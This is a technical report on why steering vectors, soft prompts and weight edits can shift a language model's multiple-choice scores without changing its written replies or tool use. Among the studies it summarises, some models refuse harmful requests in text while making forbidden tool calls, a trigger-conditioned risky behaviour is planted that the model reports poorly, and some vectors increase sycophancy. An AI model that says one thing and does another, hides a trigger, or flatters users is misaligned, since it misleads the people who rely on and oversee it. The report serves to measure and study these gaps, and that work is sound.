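# Interventions on language models that change one measurement but not the behaviour

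## What a readout is, and how an intervention can satisfy only one

Researchers can change a language model's behaviour without retraining it from scratch by putting extra material in front of its input, shifting the numbers it computes while it runs, or rewriting a few of its weights. They need a measurement to tell whether the change worked, but any one measurement captures only part of a behaviour, such as which letter the model picks on a two-option question or how a grader rates its replies. A change sometimes moves all of these measurements together, but it can also move one a long way while the others stay the same.

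### From tokens to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out the steps. The model replaces each token with a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to each vector, partly by drawing on earlier tokens. The vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state. At the top of the stack, a final matrix converts the last hidden state into logits, one score for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

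P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary. The model draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds.

An intervention is a change to a model's input, hidden states or weights that is meant to alter a behaviour. A readout is one way of measuring that behaviour.

### One behaviour, four readouts

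In an invented case, a hospital group wants its chat model to be more cautious when giving medical advice. Nobody can measure caution directly, so the engineers choose four readouts.

The A/B choice is the readout that needs the least computation. The engineers describe a patient with chest tightness, offer "(A) wait a few days" and "(B) get examined today", and stop before the model writes anything. They take the logits for the two letters and compute the cautious letter's share, exp(z_B) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)). The result depends on the answer encoding, which is how the engineers express the answers for scoring, including which letter stands for which meaning and the order of the options. The measurement also relies on the reply's first token being the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of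 a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which first-token scoring would count as an A.

To get a judged free-text reply, the engineers remove the answer options, let the model answer the patient at length, and have a person or another model rate the reply for caution, say from 0 to 4.

For an action readout, engineers give the model tools, such as functions that fetch a patient's record or draft a medication plan, and check which functions it calls and with what settings. The model might write a cautious paragraph about a drug and still order it.

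A probe score comes from inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states, and its accuracy depends on the position it reads from. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 60 medical cases to detect whether the patient needed urgent care. When the probes read from the description of the patient, they separated emergencies from other cases about equally well whether the prompt asked for a letter or for free text. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random emergency above a random non-emergency, was 0.95 to 1.00. They did worse when they read from the position just before the answer letter.

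### Readouts disagree before anyone intervenes

The four readouts don't always agree even without an intervention, so a gap between them after an intervention may not come from the intervention. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same asthma emergency, 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times with free text. GPT-5.2 picked the emergency letter 4 times but recommended emergency care in all 25 written replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro never picked the emergency letter but also recommended emergency care in all 25 written replies. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

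Free text is also an imperfect readout. When the same team ran 60 published cases through six models, free-text versions scored slightly below the original multiple-choice prompt, 78.7% against 81.8%. Some of the problem was the grading, which is part of the readout. On the four clear-cut emergencies, every free-text reply marked as not urgent enough had recommended same-day care, which the graders classified as "within 24–48 hours".

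A model that refuses a harmful request in text can also make a forbidden tool call for the same request. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, posed harmful requests in healthcare and three other fields, once in plain chat and again with tools available. Among the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to a forbidden tool call. Command R's figure is low partly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The tool versions of the requests name the tools, so the wording changed along with the readout. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, scored text and tool calls within the same interaction and still found refusals alongside forbidden calls in all six models they tested.

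A probe's results can also differ from the model's own replies. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B for 400 patient cases. The best probe told hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.98, while the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. They report the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points. That figure is somewhat suspect, because an AUC measures ranking and a detection rate depends on the chosen threshold. The mix of cases may also have made the probe's task easier. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, whereas 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages, so a probe that only recognised the source would reach an AUC of about 0.83. There is probably still a gap, but its size is hard to determine.

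Even a well-built A/B question can mismeasure behaviour if it asks the model to describe itself ("I tend to urge people to see a doctor"). Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-descriptions with human ratings of their replies. For guardedness, the trait closest to caution, the correlation was −0.14. Human raters and AI judges agreed on that trait (0.63), so the differences between models were observable. The −0.14 estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 25 models, but its interval, −0.49 to 0.16, makes it unlikely that self-description can stand in for behaviour.

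An engineer should therefore compare each readout with its own value before the intervention, and ask which readouts changed.

### Four kinds of intervention

The rest of this report relies on the distinction between trained and held-out readouts. Researchers use a trained readout to fit or select the intervention. A held-out readout measures the same behaviour, but researchers use it for neither purpose. If engineers build thirty interventions and keep the one with the best free-text ratings, free text is no longer held out, even if they didn't use it to fit any of the interventions.

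*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes a continuum of methods from prompts through hidden states to weights, and the usual interventions fall along it.

A soft prompt is a few extra vectors placed in front of a model's embedded input. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) freeze the model's weights and adjust these vectors by gradient descent to maximise the probability of a target output. The vectors need not correspond to any words. For a model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt five tokens long has 20,480 trainable numbers. In the hospital's case, the target output could be the single letter B.

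A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to hidden states while the model runs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, build theirs from A/B questions. They run each question twice, ending once with the letter for the wanted behaviour and once with the letter for its opposite, and average the difference between the hidden states at the letter:

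v = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

Panickssery and colleagues then add a multiple of v at every position after the user's prompt. The vector has a trained readout even though the method doesn't use gradient descent, because the hidden states come from the answer letters and they chose the layer by how far the vector moved A/B scores.

A probe-guided edit uses probes to choose where to change the model's activations and in which direction. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trains a probe for each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, and ranks the heads by how accurately their probes separate true answers from false ones. It then shifts the outputs of the top-ranked heads along the "truthful" direction, by a multiple of the outputs' standard deviation along that direction. The hospital would use probes for urgency instead, and the probe score would be a trained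 readout.

A knowledge edit is a change to a model, usually to its weights, meant to replace one fact it holds with another. The best-known method is ROME (Rank One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Suppose engineers want the model to hold that Velorin, a made-up drug, is unsafe in pregnancy, where it previously answered "safe". As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME treats one weight matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k* is the matrix's input at the last token of the subject, "Velorin". Gradient descent finds a value v* that makes the model output "unsafe", and the method adds a small matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k* ≈ v*. The procedure optimises the answer to one sentence. The 2022 paper notes that such edits work in only one direction, so after changing "The iconic landmark in Seattle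 is the Space Needle", a second edit is needed to change the reversed sentence.

### When only one readout moves

Suppose the hospital's soft prompt raises the cautious letter's share from 55% to 95%, but the written replies are no more cautious than before, the model drafts the same medication plans, and the urgency probe gives the same scores. This is a readout-specific artifact, a change that moves the trained readout without a matching change in held-out readouts of the same behaviour. The soft prompt may only have made the model favour the letter B, which fitting the prompt rewards as much as caution. Transfer across readouts is the extent to which an effect on the trained readout also appears on held-out ones. Transfer can be good for written replies and poor for tool calls.

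Artifacts are easy to confuse with overfitting to the training inputs. An overfitted intervention works on the patients in the training set but fails on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of steering, along with effects that vary from one prompt to the next. The usual check for overfitting is to test on new questions, but this won't detect an artifact if the new questions have the same two letters at the end. The table shows what each result means in the hospital's case.

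| | Trained readout: A/B letter | Held-out readout: free-text reply |
|---|---|---|
| Patients used in fitting | Cautious letter rises: the fitting worked | Letter rises but replies stay the same: readout-specific artifact |
| New patients | Cautious letter no longer rises: overfitting to the inputs | Letter rises but replies stay the same: readout-specific artifact |

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) reports a real experiment that fits the lower row. Raj built steering vectors by the averaging method for seven behaviours in four models, froze every setting, and then tested the vectors. They worked about as well on new A/B questions as on the questions used for selection, raising the target answer's share by an average of 0.124 and 0.125 respectively. The vectors for hallucination (making things up) also worked on a different dataset, TruthfulQA, in 7 of 8 conditions, though the model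 again had only two options to choose from.

The conditions differed in free-text replies, which an AI judge rated from 0 to 4. Steering towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, raised its score from 2.29 to 2.77, and steering away lowered it to 1.35, so that effect carried over to free text. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, when it should have raised it, although steering away from refusal did lower it. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. These figures rest on 24 prompts per behaviour and a judge that Raj did not check against human raters, so the small differences mean little. The contrast with the A/B results is still clear, and adding more A/B questions would not have revealed it.

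If the cautious hospital model also gets worse at arithmetic, that side effect is a problem, but it doesn't show whether the model's caution changed. Raj saw a similar side effect with the frozen vectors, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 10 percentage points on average, though only 14 of 56 conditions showed a clear drop individually.

An effect may also be too weak to show up in any measurement. If the cautious letter's share rises only from 55% to 56%, there is no success to explain. Slightly larger effects are harder to interpret. A letter probability registers tiny shifts that a five-point rating over two dozen replies can miss, so a weak but real gain in caution may look like an artifact. Increasing the intervention's strength would help show whether the gain is real, but only up to a point. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers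 degrade the text, and a judge cannot learn much about caution from garbled replies.

### What one readout can support

Whether success on one readout supports a claim about the behaviour is a version of an older question in psychology, that of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the standard check, which is that measurements of one construct should correlate more strongly with each other than with measurements of something else. This is a reasonable start, but for an intervention, the readouts also need to move together when it is applied. Letter choices and written replies might correlate across a hundred untouched models and still diverge once someone optimises the letters. Held-out readouts may also disagree with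 each other, in which case "caution" may not refer to a single construct.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) matches the evidence required to the claim being made. To claim that a steering vector moves a target score, researchers need only measure that score and compare the vector with random ones of the same length. To claim that it controls what the model writes, they need open-ended replies, scored independently of the multiple-choice results. By that standard, the hospital can use the A/B test alone to report that the model picks the letter of the cautious answer more often, but it cannot yet tell its doctors that the model is more careful with patients.

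An intervention that changes A/B answers sometimes changes free-text answers too. Panickssery and colleagues built their vectors from only A/B questions, and GPT-4's ratings of free-text answers moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviours they tested. They could not have predicted from an A/B result alone whether they would get this outcome or the one Raj found for refusal.

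## Why fitting one readout leaves room for artifacts

A linear model with two readouts is enough to explain why steering vectors built from answer letters also affect free text for some behaviours but not others.

### The shortest route to a higher score

Let δ be the shift that an intervention adds to a hidden state. Suppose every readout responds with weight 1 to a shared direction u, which stands for the behaviour itself, and with weight 3 to a private direction of its own, p_i. All these directions have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. The change in readout i is then

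r_i(δ) = δ·u + 3(δ·p_i)

In the hospital's case, readout 1 could be the score for B, the letter of the cautious answer, and readout 2 could be the rating of the written reply. The direction u is caution, and p_1 is whatever makes the model favour B without making it more cautious.

The engineers want to raise readout 1 by 10. A shift of a along u and b along p_1 does this whenever a + 3b = 10, and its length is √(a² + b²). The shortest such shift has a = 1 and b = 3.

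| Shift | Length | Change in readout 1 | Change in readout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u + 3p_1 (shortest) | 3.16 | 10 | 1 |
| 10u (shared direction only) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3.33p_1 (private direction only) | 3.33 | 10 | 0 |

The shift that the hospital needs is more than three times as long as the shortest one, so a method that favours small changes won't choose it. Suppose the engineers minimise (10 − r_1)² + λ|δ|², where λ sets the penalty on length. The solution is 10/(10 + λ) times (u + 3p_1). Changing λ changes the length of the shift but doesn't turn it towards u, so readout 2 always gains a tenth of what readout 1 gains. Removing the penalty doesn't help if the engineers start from zero and use gradient descent, because every step points along u + 3p_1, the direction in which readout 1 rises fastest. Training on a second readout would change the direction of the shift, as a later section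 explains.

Strong steering can also degrade the text. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this by assuming that strong steering moves hidden states further from natural ones. If that is right, the engineers can't move hidden states a long way along u and expect good prose.

### One equation, thousands of unknowns

The three shifts in the table are a small sample of the solutions. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and "raise readout 1 by 10" is a single linear equation in them, which leaves 4,095 degrees of freedom. More training prompts narrow the solutions only to the extent that the readout responds to different directions on different prompts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same problem for whole models, where a training procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the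 training distribution but behave very differently in use.

For steering vectors, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a formal result. They add a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden state at one layer and approximate the logits for prompt x as

o(x, v, α) ≈ o(x, 0, 0) + αJ(x)v

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every number in the hidden state. They make three assumptions:

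- The model's computations are differentiable almost everywhere, so the approximation makes sense.
- The prompts vary enough that different levels of a trait, such as politeness, produce distinguishable hidden states.
- The Jacobian has rank at least 1, so steering can affect the output at all.

Within the approximation, they conclude that steering vectors are not identifiable. For any v, infinitely many vectors pointing in other directions have the same effect on the logits. The proof uses a nonzero vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + βv₀) = Jv for any number β, so v + βv₀ changes the logits exactly as v does.

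A nonzero v₀ of this kind exists only if the rank of J is smaller than d, the length of the hidden state. The three assumptions don't guarantee this, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than d, so the rank could equal d. The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, so the same v₀ would have to work for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank is low in practice. Their figures, 57 to 63 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B, measure how hidden states vary across 200 prompts, not how the logits respond to a change in the hidden state. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the two.

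Their experiments don't settle it either. Adding a random vector of length 1, at right angles to v, made little difference to classifier scores for five traits, but v may be much longer than that. When they made the added vector as long as v, it moved the logits 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as steering had. They note that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits further than adding one did. However, a replacement shifts the hidden state about √2 times as far as an addition. That alone would make the ratio of the addition's effect to the replacement's 0.71, and Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's ratios were lower, down to 0.47, but in Llama v also moved the logits further than the added vectors did, which would lower the ratio even if no directions were inert.

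The theorem is also about a narrower case than artifacts, in which two vectors give the same logits and therefore the same letters, replies and tool calls. The open question in that case is which internal direction produced those outputs, and only a readout from inside the model, such as a probe at the steered layer, could tell the two apart. For an artifact to be possible, two vectors need only agree on the letter score. They can differ in everything else, even if the Jacobian has full rank.

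### Private routes in real networks

An intervention can change a single readout most directly in the last layers. The model's final matrix has one row per token, so a shift along the difference between the rows for B and A raises the letter score without changing anything the model computed earlier, and it need not help with anything else. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) reports that trained steering vectors near the output line up better with readable tokens but recover less of the performance gain they were meant to reproduce.

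Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, showed how a training objective can exploit the output's sensitivity. They copied hidden states from one input into a run on another. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it served as their reference for methods that learn which part to copy. In their two-dimensional example, copying the whole state changes it by (1, 0). The answer score responds to the direction (1, 1), so it rises by 1. Copying only the part along the single direction that raises the score most, which lies halfway between these two, raises it by 1.207, because this also moves the state 0.354 along the second coordinate, which copying the whole state leaves unchanged.

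If the angle between the natural change and the output's sensitivity is θ, a single direction can have up to ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the full copy. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained directions in fourteen models. With cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, the learned direction exceeded the full copy's effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could. When they changed only the loss, to a squared error aimed at the full copy's effect, the learned direction's effect was a median of 3.0% away from that target. This comparison shows that most of the excess came from the training objective. The excess persisted on new test prompts in 223 of 224 such cases from RAVEL, a set of factual tasks, but often disappeared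 when the test pairs used a different template. They measured only the log odds between two answers, so the models' free text may or may not have changed too.

Redundant information can also make readouts differ. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, an adjective and a verb in a film review both carry the sentiment. Replacing the hidden state of either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as replacing the whole layer, because the model could still use the other word. Similarly, an intervention could change the copy of the information about a patient's urgency that the answer letter depends on but miss another copy that a longer reply would use.

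An intervention can also push hidden states outside the range that ordinary text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods do this. They call the change harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three hidden units. One unit carries the input's value to the output, a second varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and a third can affect the output but stays constant on real inputs. Copying along the sum of the second and third units gives the same output as copying the first, even though the network doesn't use that pathway on real inputs.

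Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) planted such pathways in four language models to see whether training would find them. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. Liu and Chen then trained interventions on the altered models. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", planted pathways that push individual neurons outside their usual range produced most of the effect in 81–100% of the interventions' successes.

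In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons operating outside their natural range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the interventions from the main directions in which hidden states vary. These shares may be too low, because their check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. Training evidently uses a private route when one is available, but it is unclear how often unmodified models contain one of this kind.

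Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no state that any prompt can produce. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because prompts produce only a countable set of points, so the proof covers even tiny, harmless shifts.

### Where the linear model breaks down

Many real interventions are large. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, 2026) tested steering vectors for putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen and for translating English into Spanish in Llama. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the hidden states from a prompt with correct examples and those from the same prompt with the examples' answers shuffled. When scaled down to the length of that difference, the vectors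 produced less than 2% of the effect of copying in the hidden states from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well there, and they built the vectors by averaging, with no penalty on length. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the arithmetic above, but it means a preference for small changes can't be the only cause of artifacts. In further tests, they changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new mapping, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old label, as it would if the vectors included a direction that affected only that word.

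The linear model also gives u the same positive weight in every readout. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in attention-head outputs that line up with examples of a concept but suppress the concept when added. Adding such a direction would then move a probe score and a rating of the text in opposite directions. In other readouts, the weight may be close to zero. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the effect of a vector on Gemma-3 12B depended mainly on the setting where the researchers applied it, and much less on the one where they had trained it. A held-out readout may therefore stay flat because it responds weakly to any change in the behaviour, including a genuine one.

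### When one objective is enough

The private weight of 3 was arbitrary. With a private weight of k, the shortest shift gives an unseen readout 1/(1 + k²) of the gain in the trained one. That is 10% for k = 3, 50% for k = 1 and 90% for k = 1/3. If the readouts share most of their causes, fitting one is enough, and a second objective would add little benefit.

A high correlation between readouts in an unmodified model doesn't prove that k is small. Suppose hidden states naturally vary nine times as much along u as along each private direction. Even with k = 3, the two readouts then have a correlation of 0.9 across ordinary inputs, but the shortest shift that raises readout 1 transfers only 10% of the increase to readout 2. The engineers could do better by measuring length along each direction in units of natural variation. The shortest shift would then be 9u + 0.33p_1, which raises readout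 1 by 10 and readout 2 by 9.

Some experimental evidence supports staying close to natural states. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the hidden state in a straight line from one day to another made probability jump between days that are not neighbours. When they instead optimised the change to reproduce the model's natural spread of probability over all the days, the hidden states followed the curve on which natural ones lie. Matching a whole natural output seems to leave less room for artifacts than optimising for a single answer, though they tested only probabilities over answer words.

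In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found transfer from a much narrower objective. They trained single vectors in Gemma 3 12B to make it choose risky options, and the model then also described itself as risky. Vectors trained only on the numerical outputs of an unnamed function let the model describe the function in words and code. This worked in early layers and poorly in late ones, which is expected if routes that affect only the trained readout lie close to the output. Vectors trained for the same function from different random starting points had low similarity to each other, so having many solutions does not by itself prevent transfer.

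Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. With the vectors, the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples, but it was worse at reporting that it had a trigger than before the intervention. The same method on the same model thus transferred for one behaviour but produced an artifact for another, so researchers have to measure the private part separately for each behaviour and readout.

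## Steering vectors fitted to answer letters and answer tokens

Researchers make steering vectors mainly by averaging differences between hidden states or by running gradient descent on chosen completions. Either method can use anything from a single answer letter to a whole reply, and this choice affects what else the vector changes.

### Averaging differences

In contrastive activation addition (CAA), Panickssery and colleagues average the differences in hidden states between paired prompts to get a vector v. They then add v to a hidden state h at a chosen strength α, giving h + αv.

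Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair and keeps those that every pair shares. If B is the cautious answer to all of the hospital's questions, every pair differs in letter as well as in caution, so v contains both differences. If the engineers made A the cautious answer to half of the questions, most of the letter difference would cancel. They could also use pairs of cautious and careless replies instead of letters.

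### Gradient descent on chosen completions

The alternative is to choose a completion y_i for each prompt x_i, such as a letter, a sentence or a full reply, and search for the vector that makes these completions most likely. The researchers freeze the model's weights, start from a random vector and adjust it repeatedly to lower the loss

L(v) = −Σ_i Σ_k log p_v(y_{i,k} | x_i, y_{i,<k})

Here p_v is the steered model's probability for the k-th token of the completion, given the prompt and the completion's earlier tokens. This is teacher forcing: the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, so its mistakes cannot accumulate. If every completion is a single letter, lowering the loss is the same as raising the A/B score.

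Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, fit each vector to a single example by raising the likelihood of a wanted completion and lowering that of an unwanted one. One example puts very few constraints on a vector with thousands of numbers, so by the counting argument in the previous section, artifacts could easily arise. Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that such vectors nevertheless mediate safety-relevant behaviours, which is evidence that fitting a vector with so few constraints doesn't always produce an artifact.

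According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers usually choose the strength α after training, by sampling hundreds of steered replies for each vector. This fits the intervention to free text as well, even though the loss contains only token probabilities. Bao and colleagues train the strength together with the direction, so they need to tune the training settings only once for each layer.

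They train the vectors on the likelihood of whole responses that mention a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They test them on AxBench, where the model has to work the concept into a free-text reply and still follow the user's instruction. Vectors added to only a few tokens of the prompt did better there than vectors added throughout the text.

### Changing the letters after fitting

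An averaged vector that raises the score for "C" may have captured the answer's meaning or just the letter. Gao and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by freezing their vectors and then changing which letter stood for which answer.

Gao and colleagues used NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The prompt described a situation, listed "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and ended with "Answer:". They averaged hidden states at the prompt's last position over up to 2,048 pairs for each of three contrasts: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. Unlike Panickssery and colleagues' prompts, these did not include an answer letter, but the model was about to write one.

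They built these vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, about three quarters of the way through the layers, and tested them on new situations. If A now stands for "expected" instead of C, a vector for that meaning should make A more likely, whereas a vector for the old letter should still make C more likely. The table gives both changes in log odds, averaged over the models and contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

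| What A, B and C stand for | Change towards the old letter | Change towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

A change of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100. When the answers were relettered, the vectors kept 65% to 89% of that effect on the old letters. They kept less than half of it at best on the intended meaning, and in two rows they pushed the model away from the answer they were supposed to promote.

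The vectors probably did carry some meaning, though. If a vector only raised one letter and lowered another by the same amount, the change towards the intended meaning, averaged over the three contrasts, would be zero in the three rows where two labels trade places. In the two rows where all three labels move, it would be minus half the letter effect, or about −1.5. Four of the five measured values are above the value expected for their row, and the fifth is level with it.

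The same vectors also moved the score by 2.85 towards the right word when the model had to answer with "taboo", "normal" or "expected" instead of letters. However, Gao and colleagues got 2.62 from a control vector built from prompts containing only a label and no situation to judge. The vectors may therefore again be pushing the model towards particular tokens.

The vectors also didn't help the models tell contexts apart. With the original letters, the models ranked about 1.5 percentage points fewer pairs correctly than they did with random vectors. This is unsurprising, since the method adds the same vector whether the cook is the chef or the engineer.

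### Letters, rows and the exceptions

In all six letterings, A stayed in the top row and C in the bottom one, so the vectors might have captured the row rather than the letter. Gao and colleagues checked this by also shuffling the rows and replacing A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, for 108 combinations. The letter mattered more than the row in all four models. A vector that favoured C also favoured Z and 3, but much less. In Mistral, the effect fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3.

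When Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model had answered correctly under all six letterings, the letter effect was still larger than the meaning effect, by 0.43. This is evidence against the possibility that the models fell back on the old letters because the new ones confused them. The new letters might have confused them because their unsteered accuracy was only 47% to 51%, where guessing would give 33%.

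Qwen was an exception, with vectors that moved the intended meaning by 2.20 and the old identifier by 1.55 across the 108 combinations. In the other three models, the vectors moved the identifier clearly more than the meaning (0.56 against 0.08 in Llama). The same split appeared on MNLI, a dataset of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen's vectors favoured the meaning under all five new letterings, and the other models' vectors favoured the letter. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gemma's vectors favoured the letter even though the model answered about two thirds of the MNLI questions correctly without steering.

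Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that people have labelled bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result to NormBank. Averaged over the four models, the meaning effect was positive and larger than the letter effect under every new lettering. This experiment differed in several ways, including the prompts and how Gao and colleagues paired the examples. They also steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma at middle layers rather than three quarters of the way up, which may matter a good deal.

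### Where the letter effect sits

To compare layers fairly, Gao and colleagues rescaled each model's NormBank vectors to the same length and measured changes in probability. The table gives averages over the four models, and its last two columns cover only the new letterings.

| Depth of the layer | Effect with the original letters | Effect on the old letter | Letter effect minus meaning effect |
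|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.208 |

Halfway through the model's layers, the vectors slightly favoured the answer's meaning over its letter. At 75% depth, they favoured the letter by a wide margin and had their largest effect with the original letters. An engineer who chose the layer by its score on the original questions would therefore have picked the one where the vector depended most on the lettering.

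The token position mattered even more. Gao and colleagues built a second set of vectors from hidden states at the end of the situation, before the question and options appeared, and added them at "Answer:" as before. The letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004, and rescaling the vectors didn't restore it. The effect on the intended meaning also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, so the new vectors did very little and were no improvement.

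They also looked for the part of the vector responsible. For a prompt and a pair of letters a and b, the gradient

g = ∇_h [z(a) − z(b)]

is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the logit of a over that of b fastest. Gao and colleagues computed these gradients for many prompts and found that between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured more than 90% of them. They then split each steering vector into the part that lies along these directions and the remainder. The first part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and produced 96.3% of the letter effect on its own. The remainder had 84.6% of the squared length and produced 1.0%.

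This is partly true by construction, since Gao and colleagues picked the directions for their influence on letters. The share of the averaged vectors' length in these directions is more informative. In Llama, four directions out of 4,096 held 18.5% of the squared length, compared with about 0.1% for a random vector. These directions behave like the private direction p_1 in the previous section's linear model. Steering with the average gradient itself, which doesn't depend on what is taboo or expected, had nearly twice the averaged vector's effect on letters (0.417 against 0.215). Steering with only the difference between the two letters' rows in the model's final matrix had 71% of the averaged vector's effect.

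Removing the letter directions left only a weak vector for social norms, which moved the intended meaning by 0.006, a third as much as the full vector did. Averaging vectors from several ways of lettering the answers was more useful and reduced the dependence on letters in all four models.

### Multiple choice against written replies

Gao and colleagues also tested vectors for three of Panickssery and colleagues' behaviours (hallucination, refusal and sycophancy), comparing their effect on A/B questions with their effect on written replies. Three AI judges rated 918 replies from 0 to 10. On a sample of 180, the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with those of human raters who didn't know which replies came from a steered model. The two columns below use different scales and steering strengths, so only the pattern is comparable.

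| Vector | Model | Change in A/B score | Change in rating of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 2 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Hallucination | Llama 2 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Refusal | Llama 2 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal | Llama 2 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 2 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 2 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |

The refusal vector raised the A/B score about as much as the hallucination vector did, but neither model refused measurably more in its replies. The sycophancy vector didn't raise the A/B score, but it made replies more sycophantic by 1.11 points on average, with most of the increase coming from the 7B model. An engineer who saw only the A/B results would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the sycophancy vector. Only the hallucination vector raised both measures on average, and it barely changed the 7B model's replies.

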